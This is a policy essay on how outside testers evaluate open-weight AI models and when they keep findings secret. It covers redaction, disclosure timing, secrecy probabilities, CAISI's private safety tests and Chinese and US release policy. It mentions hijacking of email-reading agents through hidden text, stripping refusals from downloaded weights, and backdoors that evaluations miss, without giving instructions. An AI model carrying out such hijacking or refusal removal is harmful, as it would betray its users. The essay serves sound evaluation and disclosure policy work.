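More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that would allow only a narrow, time-limited redaction process. Companies could use this process to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. The time limit would be an improvement, but the exception for intellectual property is broad. Anthropic could probably have used it to justify many of the cuts to METR's report.

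An evaluator may also keep quiet without being told to. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator who worries that he will lose a job offer and any future invitation if his report is critical. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluation, can't deal with this because the company decides who gets access next time. METR's disagreement with Anthropic about the warning threshold suggests that some evaluators will risk annoying their hosts, but a reader can't tell what an evaluator chose to leave out.

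Withholding evidence would matter less if evaluators had settled methods, because readers could then trust a conclusion once they knew the evaluator had followed them. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no such methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and argues that the field can't develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. On this view, Anthropic's cuts did more damage than similar cuts to a financial audit would, because outsiders needed the evidence to judge the method as well as the result.

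### Testing without a contract

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past evaluations and how METR got access to each model. It labels the evaluations of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 "Partnership", and those of DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and a later set of DeepSeek and Qwen models "No company involvement". METR didn't need DeepSeek's permission to test its models, so DeepSeek had no chance to ask for cuts to the report in exchange for access.

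A paying customer can test a closed model without a special agreement too, but the developer can close the account.

A licence could forbid people who download a model from publishing test results, as some database software licences do. Apache 2.0, the licence on several of Alibaba's open models, has no such clause. A developer that added one would struggle to enforce it against a foreign government, and test results that nobody could discuss would do little to persuade customers that the model is safe.

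A developer can still require a contract from a tester who wants something besides the weights. The security partners that tested GLM-5.3 before its release may well have promised Z.AI to keep some things confidential. A developer can also set terms for showing an evaluator its training data or internal test results. These trade secrets are about as safe at an open-weight developer as at a closed one, although anyone can study the published model's design. For example, downloading a model would not reveal METR's finding about Anthropic's research speed.

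Governments can require their own testers to keep findings secret. If the United States classified a finding about Kimi K3.1 Pro, its officials could not disclose it, but an institute in Nairobi that got the same result could still publish it.

### When nobody can fix the flaw

A security researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and waits, often for about three months, before publishing. The wait gives the maker time to write a fix and users time to install it, so many targets are already safe by the time attackers read about the flaw.

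This works because the people who run the faulty program want the fix. A hospital that learns of a security flaw in its software will usually try to fix it. But if a model helps people write malware, the person running it may be the attacker, who has no reason to install a safer version. Even if Z.AI trained a new GLM model to refuse such requests, criminals who had kept the old files could go on using them.

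Whether it makes sense to wait therefore depends on who can act in the meantime.

| What the tester finds in an open-weight model | Who can do something about it | Is it worth waiting before publishing? |
|---|---|---|
| It helps with attacks, or anyone can remove its refusals | Possible victims, but nobody can change the attackers' copies | Not for a fix to the model |
| Hidden text in an email can hijack it | Honest users can switch to a better version or add filters | Yes, for a short time |
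| It has found a new flaw in a web browser | The browser's maker | Yes, until most users have the fix |
| It gives real help with a biological weapon | Health authorities and laboratory suppliers, slowly | The details may never be safe to publish |

The usual practice still works almost unchanged in the second row, because the user is the victim. It also works in the third row, because the flaw is in someone else's software. A tester might even want to wait longer than usual there, since GLM-5.3 was able to turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had installed them. Waiting for the developer has lost its purpose only in the first row, but that row contains most of what a dangerous-capability evaluation looks for.

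A developer can still change every copy of a model before it posts the weights. Testers who get the model early can therefore reasonably report a problem in private and give the developer until the release to deal with it. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 before its weights were out, which gave defenders up to four days of warning. Moonshot could in principle have delayed the release during those days, though four days is very little time to retrain and retest a model.

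### Warning defenders, instructing attackers

A published finding tells defenders what to expect, but it may also teach attackers something they did not know. Let *a* be the probability that attackers already know what the model can do. If they do know, a public warning prevents an amount of harm *B*. If they don't, publication teaches them and causes an amount of harm *H*. On this simple picture, a tester should publish if

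*aB* > (1 − *a*)*H*, which is the same as *a* > *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*).

If teaching attackers would do three times as much harm as a warning would prevent, the tester should publish when the chance that attackers already know, *a*, is more than 75 per cent. Open weights raise *a*, because attackers can test the model as easily as anyone else, in private and for as long as they like. They don't raise it to 100 per cent, because a criminal gang may not have the skill to run a good test, or may not have tested this model yet.

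*H* also depends on how much the tester reveals. The institutes reported that Kimi K3 could attack small and weakly defended company networks if someone gave it a foothold. Attackers learn little from this, because they could easily have guessed that a strong new model was worth trying, but companies with such networks learn that their problem is more urgent than they thought. Publishing the complete instructions that led to the successful attack would have increased the danger considerably without adding much to the warning.

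Some defenders need more detail than the warning gives. A company that hosts open models for customers can block a harmful prompt only if it knows what the prompt looks like, and a browser maker can't fix a flaw from a summary. Testers can send those details privately to the people who can use them while telling everyone else what the model can do. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report similarly warns that people can strip refusals out of a downloaded model and names one well-known method, but gives no instructions.

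The formula leaves out the harm done by false alarms. If an institute warns every hospital about every new model, the hospitals will stop reading the warnings. The formula also assumes that a warning is useful only if attackers already know, so it misses the benefit to defenders of a warning that arrives before attackers catch up. This second omission makes it a little too favourable to silence.

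### How long a secret can last

The more people who can test a model, the harder it is for any of them to keep a finding secret. Suppose that *n* testers work independently, and that each has a probability *p* of finding and publishing a particular result. The chance that nobody publishes it is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The numbers in this example are invented. If half of all testers look at the model, 40 per cent of those find the problem, and half of those publish, then the probability *p* that any one tester publishes the problem is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. With two testers, the probability that the problem stays secret is 0.9² = 81 per cent. With twenty, it falls to 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent.

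| Chance that each tester finds and publishes the result | 2 testers | 5 testers | 20 testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 98% | 95% | 82% |
| 10 per cent | 81% | 59% | 12% |
| 30 per cent | 49% | 17% | 0.1% |

The top row could describe a biological finding. Few testers have the knowledge to make it, and those who do may agree that they shouldn't publish it. The finding could then stay secret even if the weights were on a million computers, because secrecy depends on how many people can and will run the test. Most countries still can't run it (see "What testing costs and who can do it"). The bottom row is closer to a score on a free hacking test that a good engineer can run in a week.

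The chance of disclosure grows with time as well as with the number of testers. If each tester has an independent 10 per cent chance of disclosing the secret each month, the probability that two testers keep it for six months is 0.9¹², or about 28 per cent. The developer of a closed model can stop this risk from growing by withdrawing the model, but downloaded open weights stay available.

Real testers are not independent, and this generally helps secrets survive. Imagine an even chance that the problem is too obscure for any of the twenty testers to find. If it isn't, each has a 20 per cent chance of finding and publishing it. The average for each tester is still 10 per cent, but the secret now survives with a probability of

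0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8²⁰ ≈ 51 per cent,

instead of 12. Testers can miss the same problem because they all run the same free tests, or keep quiet about it because they depend on the same companies. METR, for example, has worked with five large AI developers, is a partner of UK AISI and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. That experience presumably makes all three better at testing. But if METR's methods had a blind spot, the two public bodies might well share it. Twenty institutes that rerun CAISI's tests are useful for checking CAISI's scores, but they are a poor substitute for twenty that think up tests of their own.

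The formula also leaves out attackers, who don't want to publish what they find. Suppose that ten hostile groups each have an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the problem. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. If only two public-minded testers are looking, each with the same chance of finding it, there is a 0.65 × 0.81, or about 53 per cent, chance that the public doesn't know about the problem but at least one attacker does and benefits from the secrecy.

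With ten hostile groups, the 65 per cent is still below the 75 per cent at which the tester in the earlier example should publish. With fifteen groups it would be 79 per cent, so the tester should publish. A government that was right to withhold a finding on release day may therefore need to publish it a few months later, when more people have the hardware and skill to discover it.

### What CAISI published and what it kept

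CAISI had no contract with Z.AI when it tested GLM-5.2, so its report is a fair guide to what a government chooses to keep secret about an open model. CAISI published its conclusions, including the unwelcome one that the model helps build attacks on a browser. The report lists scores for nine capability tests, all of which are public except PortBench, the programming test.

Nearly all the safety tests are private. CAISI used its own hijacking test, 30 malicious hacking requests and biology questions, and has not released them. The only public part is the set of ten ExploitBench tasks that GLM-5.2 never refused. Outsiders can therefore check CAISI's findings about the model's capabilities much more easily than its findings about the model's safeguards.

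The difference is justified because a developer that got hold of the 30 requests could train its next model to refuse them without changing anything else. The model would get an almost perfect score and be no safer. This would take very little work, whereas to raise a hacking score, a developer has to make the model somewhat better at hacking, or at least have it memorise some long solutions.

Publishing the attacks that CAISI's automated system develops for the hijacking test would also give attackers working instructions for hijacking an AI agent that reads someone's email. CAISI instead described the test in general terms, as a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, and showed how the success rate rose as the system tried more attacks. A company that uses GLM-5.2 can learn from this roughly how much effort an attacker would need, without attackers getting anything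 to copy.

Open weights make test questions easier to keep secret. Z.AI, for example, never saw the questions that CAISI put to GLM-5.2. The Kimi K3 assessment also used some private tests, which the institutes probably ran through Moonshot's service. If so, the institutes may not be able to rely on the same questions for Moonshot's next model, because the company might train on them, deliberately or not.

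For biology, the test questions may be dangerous. A novice who wants to make a pathogen more harmful may not know what to ask, and a well-made list of sensitive questions would tell them. The marking scheme is more dangerous than the questions. CAISI graded each answer to its hacking requests by counting how many keywords it contained from a list for that request. A biology test that checked whether the advice was correct would need a much fuller answer key, which would be close to a set of instructions.

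Detailed findings in biology are hard to publish for the same reason. A report can usefully warn that a model can help a trained biologist with a dangerous procedure. But if it also names the procedure, quotes the model's best answer and explains why that answer would work, it helps an attacker even if he never downloads the model. Defenders can also do less with the details, because a new vaccine takes far longer than a browser fix. In the earlier formula, *B* is therefore small for most readers, and *H* is very large. Firms that make DNA to order are an exception because they could screen for particular sequences, and a government can tell them in private.

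When a test is private, outsiders have to trust the score. An institute can reduce the need for trust by publishing a few sample questions, lending the whole test to a second institute, or publishing a digital fingerprint of the questions with the score. When the test is out of date, it can release the questions, and anyone can use the fingerprint to confirm that they are the ones the institute used. This last method would work for PortBench but not for the biology questions, which may be just as dangerous in ten years.

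The reasons for keeping test questions private don't apply to the rules of a testing scheme. A developer that knows the questions in advance can cheat, but it learns little it could misuse from a rule about which kinds of risk the government checks or who sees the result. The White House did not plan to publish its framework for evaluating advanced models, and only the participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In September, groups from the left and the right asked for its release, Semafor reports. If the framework were published, American allies would know what it means when a model has passed.

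### Secrets and universal membership

Suppose, again with an invented number, that each government that receives a secret has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it. If the ten members of the International Network receive it, the chance that it stays secret is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. If all 193 member states of the United Nations receive it, the chance is 0.99¹⁹³, or about 14 per cent. A UN body that shared its test questions with every member would probably not be able to keep them private.

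A UN testing team could keep its test questions secret and give governments only the results. Inspectors already handle companies' secrets under strict rules when they enforce the treaty banning chemical weapons, which nearly every state has joined. But the testing team would in some ways be a small club again, and the other states would have to trust its members. They might find that easier if the team included specialists from both the United States and China.

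Any such group would also need good security. METR (2026) sorts the information it holds into six levels of confidentiality, from public to sealed off inside the organisation. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers searched METR's systems for weaknesses and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. A UN office with the world's best test of whether AI models can help make biological weapons would attract more capable thieves, some of them probably working for member states.

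The UN can avoid most of this burden if it sticks to findings that open weights have made hard to hide. It could publish what an open model can do, along with the model's digital fingerprint and the public tests that support the claim, and send the same warning to every government on the same day. A grid operator in a country that belongs to none of the small groups would then learn of the danger from the UN as early as one in London. The institute that found instructions an attacker could use would share them only with whoever could fix the affected software.

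Developers can still keep information about closed models confidential. The UN Panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident relied on other people's disclosures, so the Panel lacked any evidence that OpenAI left out of them. The Panel could ask for confidential access, as Byrne's committee did. But Anthropic has so far turned that committee down, even though it belongs to the parliament of one of the company's most important foreign partners. A panel that reports to 193 governments would probably find it harder to persuade Anthropic.

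## Whether weights will keep being released

A developer can keep its next model private even though nobody can recall the models it has already published. An institute in Nairobi that stores a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro can still test it in ten years, whatever Moonshot or the Chinese government decides in the meantime, but it has no right to Moonshot's next model. Outsiders can therefore test strong new models only while developers choose to publish them and governments allow it.

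### How quickly a stored model goes out of date

If open releases stopped while closed models kept improving, the capability lag would grow by one month every month. A lag of four to eight months would become 16 to 20 months after a year. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, American models had been gaining about 54 points a month on its scale. A year at that rate is 648 points, and

10^(648 ÷ 400) ≈ 42.

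The newest closed model would then have about 42 times the odds of success of the best closed model from a year earlier. On tasks where the older model succeeded half the time, the newer one would succeed almost 98 per cent of the time. The stored open model would trail by even more, because it was already behind when the releases stopped.

Testing the stored weights would still be worthwhile, since attackers would have them too. But testers would learn little about the newest closed models, and governments with privileged access to those models would regain most of the advantage they had lost when weights were open.

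Access to a hosted model can end much faster. In June 2026 the US government ordered that foreign nationals be denied access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The government later lifted the controls on Fable. A foreign ministry testing Fable at the time would have had to stop, but it could have carried on testing a downloaded model.

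A government that may want to test today's open models later should download them now and record each file's digital fingerprint. If Hugging Face took the files down, the government would still have its copies.

### Openness and control in Beijing

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that China's leaders want both openness and control and haven't decided how to balance them. Webster disagrees with people who took Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech in Shanghai as a promise that Chinese weights would stay open. Openness was the first of four views on AI that Xi set out, but the second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and Xi closed by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about openness also goes back to a 2017 government plan, where it referred to sharing technology in general.

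The Chinese government could stop the releases. Webster infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, and gives several reasons why they might like open releases. Open models have shown that China is closer to the American frontier than many people thought. They also create goodwill abroad, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and put pressure on American developers' high prices.

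Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a clampdown, because the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely and the strongest models need expensive hardware. A cyber threat to China's own interests seems a more likely trigger. In an article by Shen (2026), the US-China technology researcher Mark Witzke similarly argues that as open models approach the risks of Mythos, China may decide, like the United States, that such models are too dangerous to release.

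China's Ministry of Commerce has discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The report cites three people familiar with meetings the ministry held in June and July with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. Two of the three said the discussions included open models. The rules might cover only future models, and it was unclear whether the government would adopt any.

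At a meeting in May, Chinese legal experts had already proposed a three-level system. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file paperwork. More advanced technology would go through a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or inside China. Under such a system, foreign governments could still download many Chinese models, but not the ones they most need to test.

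### What Chinese companies have decided since August

No general ban had followed by early December, but several companies had become more cautious. On 14 August, Z.AI announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company deliberately trained it on such tasks. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. Wagner isn't a neutral observer, since Concordia AI wrote its risk framework with Z.AI.

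After a short delay, Z.AI published the weights under the permissive MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking.

Moonshot tried to make the model itself less dangerous. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

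| Model | Tasks solved | Weights available? |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% | No |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but it was still far better at hacking than Kimi K3. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, and by its own figures it succeeded, since V4.1-Flash scored higher. Outsiders can test the three published models, but only Moonshot can test the fourth. So even after an open release, a developer can hold a more dangerous version that nobody else can examine.

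Despite these precautions, Moonshot published a very strong model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58. No open-weight model had come so close to the top of that ranking.

In November, Alibaba withheld the weights of its new flagship model, Qwen4-Max. In early December, DeepSeek briefly posted a policy that the Chinese press described as the company's first statement of when it would withhold a model's weights. Chinese companies may therefore stop releasing the weights of their best models even if Beijing doesn't order them to.

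The companies have financial reasons both to keep releasing weights and to stop. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) lists several ways to earn money from open releases, including hosted services, agent platforms and customised models. An investor quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* expects these releases to take market share, and perhaps revenue, from American companies with closed models. Webster adds that free models help start-ups attract investors and staff, and that a shortage of chips makes it hard for them to serve many users while training new models. A company that can't serve many users itself loses less by letting others run its model.

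Anyone who downloads an open model can sell access to it, unless the licence forbids this, so a company with a large cloud business, such as Alibaba, may earn more from a model that only it can host. Two US House committees report that some developers' new licences require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. This brings in money while leaving the weights available to testers.

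Official support has also continued. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published its article on 27 November, months after the ministry's meetings. It cites government figures of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. It also reports, with approval, that Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, says institutions abroad now use these models as important research samples, so a Chinese company can apparently present foreign testing as an achievement.

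### What the House chairmen fear

In Washington, the main worry is that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a joint report on 20 November 2026. The announcement, House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. The chairmen had spent seven months looking into how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, use them. They make five findings:

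1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of this use is hard to track.
2. Companies choose them for their price, their performance and the freedom to customise them, and the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative.
3. Much of the models' apparent progress comes from capabilities that Chinese developers extracted from American models.
4. China distributes open weights deliberately to make other countries dependent, and its companies have begun to charge.
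5. The risks grow as the models improve, and their behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

The chairmen compare the models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace such equipment. The chairmen argue that models will be harder to remove, because companies can adapt and rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin.

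They also claim that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in hacking. They cite an American developer's finding in September that Z.AI's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which had come out five months earlier. That developer competes with Z.AI, and five months is not very different from six. But Mythos Preview had jumped ahead of the earlier trend, so if the finding is right, open models took no longer than usual to catch up with it.

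The fifth finding matters most for testers because an ordinary evaluation can easily miss a backdoor, whether the model is Chinese or American. This makes a clean result less trustworthy, but it is a poor reason to deny testers access to the model's files.

### Banning the use of a model and banning its download

The chairmen recommend that the government build an American alternative, find out which models are running where, share information about threats, punish the illicit extraction of capabilities, and set lasting rules with allies. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they cite Huawei to warn that removing Chinese models later would take years. The chairmen want to keep these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

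None of this has to stop anyone from downloading a model to test it. A power company that uses Qwen to manage its customer records creates the dependence that the chairmen fear, but a laboratory that runs the same model for a month on an offline computer does not. A badly written rule could cover both, so a legislator who wants to protect outside testing would need to exempt it explicitly.

The possible restrictions differ greatly in their effect on testers:

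| Restriction | Effect on testers in the United States | Effect on testers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The US bars Chinese models from federal work | Some may need an exemption | None |
| A developer makes large commercial users negotiate | Little, unless the licence also limits testing | The same |
| The US bans downloads of Chinese models | They lose lawful access | They may have to use a host outside the United States |
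| China bars the publication of its strongest models | They need the developer's permission | The same |

A ban on downloads would mainly hurt American researchers. Hugging Face, an American company, would presumably have to remove the files, but other governments could get them from a Chinese platform such as ModelScope. Only the last restriction would keep new models from testers everywhere, so outside testing depends more on decisions in China than on the House report.

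American politicians may increase the supply of open weights. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Two senior House Republicans also urged President Trump to support cheap American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. If American companies responded by releasing the weights of strong models, a Kenyan institute would have new models to test even if Beijing closed off its own.

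### Checking the risks before release

Two proposals would let developers go on publishing most models but require a risk assessment first. In the framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026, Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh four things together:

- where people will run the model, and under what oversight;
- who might misuse it, from ordinary users to groups with as much money and skill as a developer;
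- what the most capable of those groups could get out of the weights by modifying them;
- how well society could withstand the harm.

A release is too dangerous when the first three outweigh the fourth. Tse and colleagues want a lower limit for open models than for hosted ones, because a developer can't ban a user or add a filter after publishing the weights. The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

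| Zone | What the developer should do | Who could test the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Publish them | Anyone |
| Yellow | Release them in stages, or only to approved users, or offer a hosted service while it assesses the risk | Vetted testers, until full release if there is one |
| Red | Suspend the release | The developer and anyone it invites |

The assessment includes marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. Models that exceed the best closed ones would get the most intensive checks, including a third-party audit, while models well below the frontier would get light ones. Moonshot's comparison with V4.1-Flash is an example of this reasoning. The weakness of the reasoning, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge, is that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, even if each looks acceptable by itself.

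A greater weakness is that the developer applies the framework to its own model. Z.AI would have to place a model in the red zone knowing that Moonshot might publish a similar one the following week.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, would give outside bodies a larger role. Its July 2025 paper, *Beyond the Binary*, proposes that a model should be only as open as its developer can show to be safe. AI safety institutes would develop the risk limits and the tests, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Developers could submit a safety case, a structured argument that links each claim about a model to evidence.

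Most models could still be fully open under this proposal. If a model exceeded the limits but was valuable to science, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. Medical databases such as the UK Biobank vet their users in a similar way. Others could experiment in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can use the model without getting its files. The think tank accepts that some future models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements, which would leave most of the world without access.

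### A new group of privileged testers

Both proposals would restore some of the access advantage that open weights remove, because someone has to examine the model before its release. Tse and colleagues recommend that auditors have full access to the weights and internal states. Those auditors would know about a danger first and might be able to persuade the developer to delay the release.

The vetted testers' head start could be short. GLM-5.3's security partners had about two weeks with the model before Z.AI published the weights, while a government with early access to a closed American model might have five to nine months. Two weeks may also be too little for a thorough check, since CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2. But if a model stayed in the yellow zone, the vetted testers could keep their advantage for years, leaving other governments roughly where they are now with closed models.

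The new group might not have the same members as today's clubs. Z.AI chose the partners for GLM-5.3 itself, but if Beijing adopted the legal experts' proposal, whoever carried out the security reviews would be the first to test advanced Chinese models. *Beyond the Binary* recommends that the network of AI safety institutes help set common standards, but China doesn't belong to it, so Chinese developers have little reason to give its members unreleased weights. They might also be afraid to share them. One person told Reuters that officials at the ministry's meetings had discussed making any leak of proprietary AI technology a national security offence.

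### Rules that could let more states in

In their framework, Tse and colleagues write that the same model can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on how resilient the society receiving it is. They don't use this to argue for a wider group, but it supports one, because publishing weights makes the model available to every society at once. A developer in Beijing may know how well Chinese banks could withstand an attack, but it probably knows much less about hospitals in Lagos. A Nigerian tester could tell the developer about those hospitals before the release, while it can still change its decision.

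Developers could admit testers under published criteria, such as having secure machines and trained staff and promising not to pass the weights on. An institute from any country could then apply, and a developer would have to give a reason for refusing it. Countries that couldn't meet the criteria alone could apply through a shared regional institute. The rules could also reserve places for at least one institute from a rival power and one from a country without a leading AI company, to keep the developer from choosing only friendly testers.

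Sandboxes would let institutes test a model even if they can't protect its weights, but whoever runs the sandbox can see the test questions. A third party that both the developer and the testers trust could run it instead, though the developer would then have to give that party the weights.

The rules should also cover states that don't take part. The testers could send every government their report on release day. If the developer decided not to publish the weights, a summary of the reasons would matter even more, because outsiders would have no other way to learn about the danger. A UN body could write the admission criteria and distribute these reports without handling the weights.

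How many institutes should hold the files depends on how much harm a leak would do. Each additional institute makes a leak more likely, and a leak can't be undone. If the developer plans to publish the model in two weeks, a leak only brings the release forward by a few days, so the developer can admit many testers. If it never intends to publish, a leak could give attackers a dangerous model, so it would have good reason to give the files to only a few institutes and let the rest use a sandbox.
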